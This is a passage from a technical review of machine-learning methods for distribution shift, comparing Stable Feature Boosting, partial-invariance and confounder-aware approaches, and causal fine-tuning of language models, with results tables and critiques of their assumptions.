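*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives a case where this fails. Let the stable feature $X_S$ and the unstable feature $X_U$ be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1. In one domain the label is $X_S X_U$, and in another it is $X_S(1-X_U)$. The unlabelled data have the same distribution in both domains, so no method could tell them apart without labels. The relation between $X_S$ and the label is also the same, but the relation between $X_U$ and the label is reversed. SFB would ignore $X_U$ and be right 75% of the time, while a developer with labels could reach 100%.

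Dependence can also make SFB overconfident. If the "unstable" feature in Coloured MNIST were a second copy of the digit's shape, the correction would give a probability of 1.5. The algorithm would cut this to 1, so the model would be certain of predictions that are wrong a quarter of the time. A scanner's mark could cause a milder version of this problem. If the sickest patients have the most visible disease and are also scanned on a portable machine, the mark partly duplicates the information that the visible disease provides.

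SFB still scored 88.6% on synthetic data designed to break the condition. The paper suggests that the violation may be weak in the test domain or that a weaker condition may be enough. The equations for the data suggest that the network's access to both inputs may also explain the score. The unstable input is a noisy copy of the label that flips whenever the stable input is 1, so a network that sees both can undo the flip and recover a feature that satisfies the condition. ERM's score of 11.6% suggests that networks do learn to undo it, because the unstable input alone carries no information about the label. The result is therefore weak evidence that SFB tolerates dependence.

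### Results for Stable Feature Boosting

The table gives accuracy in the test domains. For PACS, each row is the artistic style left out of training.

| Test | ERM | IRM | SFB before adaptation | SFB after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent given the label | 9.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Synthetic, dependent inputs | 11.6% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Coloured MNIST | 27.9% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
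| PACS, photographs | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS, art | 79.3% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| PACS, cartoons | 74.3% | 75.4% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| PACS, sketches | 65.4% | 65.6% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% |

The large gains are all on artificial data. Adaptation added a useful but much smaller 2.1 to 2.9 points on PACS, and Jiang and Veitch's method did even better on art, at 82.5%. At the new hospital, adaptation made almost no difference. The researchers expect SFB to help only where enforcing stability helps, and IRM and ERM had the same accuracy at this hospital. A lower learning rate and earlier stopping helped far more, raising the accuracy of both IRM and ERM from around 70% to around 90%.

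The Coloured MNIST results also depended partly on labels from the test domain. SFB adapted the model without them, but the researchers used labelled validation data from that domain to choose the training settings, as is standard for this dataset.

The researchers also varied how often colour agreed with the label and compared SFB with a simpler approach that retrains all layers of an IRM network on the network's own predictions.

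| Colour agrees with label | ERM | IRM | IRM retrained on its own predictions | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 70.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| 0% | 7.6% | 69.4% | 98.2% | 98.9% |

Simple retraining did nearly as well as SFB where colour was informative. SFB was mainly better where colour was useless, because it kept the stable predictor's accuracy while retraining lost about six points. Starting from a stable predictor was essential, since retraining an ERM model on its own predictions in the domain with fully reversed colours reduced its accuracy from 7.6% to zero.

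### Other uses of unlabelled inputs

SFB needs some features whose relation to the label is stable. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow that relation to change, provided that part of it stays fixed. They require a set of features $X_S$ for which

$$P(Y^e=y\mid X_S^e=x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi^e(x)\big)$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every domain, so the developer can learn it from the training data. The function $\psi^e$ changes between domains but does not involve the label, so unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate it.

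For example, suppose that at every hospital a blood marker averages 10 in ill patients of a certain age and 4 in healthy patients of that age. The chance of illness at that age may differ between hospitals, so IRM could not use age alone. If the marker averages 5.5 among patients of that age at a new hospital, then $(5.5-4)/(10-4)=25\%$ of them are ill, so the developer learns how age relates to illness there without needing any diagnoses.

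The method needs an effect of the label, such as the blood marker, whose average for each label and age is the same everywhere. Those averages must also differ between labels, and with more than two labels the method needs more than one such effect. If the new hospital's laboratory reported every value one unit too high, the estimated chance of illness would be about 17 percentage points too high. Goddard and Xiang report that their method consistently beat the alternatives they tested on simulated data and on measurements from the light tunnel.

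In *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026) use unlabelled target inputs to avoid the influence of a hidden confounder. In their linear model, the confounder affects the inputs only along certain directions, which are weighted combinations of features. In one example, they predict the economic output of European regions from features that include urbanisation and institutional quality. A model trained on rural regions must work in urban ones, where urbanisation will differ but institutional quality may be a more stable predictor.

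Their method chooses a small set of directions $V$ and weights $w$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{S}}\big[(Y-X^\top Vw)^2\big]+\kappa\|w\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\big\|V^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}[XX^\top]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{S}}[XX^\top]\big)V\big\|_F^2$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the source domain and $\mathcal{T}$ the target. The first term is the source error and the second discourages large weights. The third penalises directions along which the inputs vary differently in the two domains, so $\eta$ controls how much stability counts against accuracy. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove a bound on how much the risk can rise from source to target. It exceeds the smallest rise possible for a predictor that avoids the confounded directions by an amount that shrinks as $\eta$ grows. Multiplying $\eta$ by eight cuts this extra amount to a quarter.

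A strong penalty discards any information the confounder carries about the label. The method also assumes that the confounder's distribution changes but its effects do not. Coloured MNIST breaks this assumption. About half the images are red in every domain, so a method restricted to one direction would incur no penalty for using colour, and it would rely on colour because colour predicts the label better in training. SFB can use the changed correlation between shape and colour to reverse the colour rule, because its stable predictor already relies on shape.

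### Causal fine-tuning

*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* addresses the case where developers have only one training domain and no target data. Its example is a sentiment classifier for product reviews. If most Amazon reviews in the training data are positive, the model may learn to associate the word "Amazon" with positive reviews, then fail when most Amazon reviews are negative.

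The method splits a language model's representation of a text into two parts. One part, $C$, is meant to capture the stable content. The method learns $C$ by comparing the original pretrained model with its fine-tuned copy and looking for what their representations have in common. The other part, $\Phi$, comes from the model's first layer and is meant to capture low-level cues such as the name of the website. The prediction is then an average over the cues of other texts:

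$$p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x))=\mathbb{E}_{\Phi'}\big[p(y\mid \Phi',C)\big]$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means setting the text from outside, which breaks its link with the hidden confounder. In practice, the method combines a review's content with the cues of each of 20 randomly chosen texts and averages the 20 predictions.

Suppose a review's content favours "positive" by 3 to 1, and the website's name multiplies or divides those odds by 9. The probability of "positive" is then 96% with one name and 25% with the other. If both names are equally common, averaging the two probabilities gives 61%, so the averaged prediction is "positive", as the content suggests, whichever name the review contains.

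This adjustment is valid only if the cues affect the label solely through the content and the shift does not change how the content relates to the label. The two versions of the model must also differ enough to reveal which information is stable. When given two identical versions, the method performed like ordinary fine-tuning. These assumptions are meant to guide the method's design, not to describe language literally.

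The method was tested by inserting "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" into reviews, so that the marker matched the label 90% of the time in training. The scores in the table combine precision and recall and are out of 100. Weight averaging is a simple alternative that averages a network's weights from several points in training and makes no causal assumptions.

| Marker matches label | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning | Causal fine-tuning, content only |
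|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| 70% | 78.1 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 78.9 |
| 50% | 64.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 66.8 |
| 30% | 51.4 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 54.6 |
| 10% | 37.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 | 42.3 |

Causal fine-tuning lost less than a point in the familiar domain and gained more than 11 points when the marker's meaning reversed. But its score was 41 points lower in the second test than in the first, so the content part must have kept much of the information about the marker.

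The reason for the gain over the content-only version is also unclear. The published algorithm shuffles the cues during training as well, which removes their connection with the label. An ideal classifier would then learn to ignore them, and the adjustment would make no difference. Some of the gain may therefore come from the random variation that shuffling adds to training.

Weight averaging did nearly as well as causal fine-tuning. The difference was not statistically significant at 70% or 50%, and the researchers did not test the larger shifts. Weight averaging did better in another experiment, which attached misleading endings to common words such as "the". With the endings reversed, it scored 59.8 on Amazon reviews, compared with 56.4 for causal fine-tuning. Making the misleading signal four times stronger put causal fine-tuning ahead by 1.3 points, but at eight times the original strength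 the two were almost equal. Causal fine-tuning's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrank with more training data and was no longer significant at around 7,000 reviews per class.
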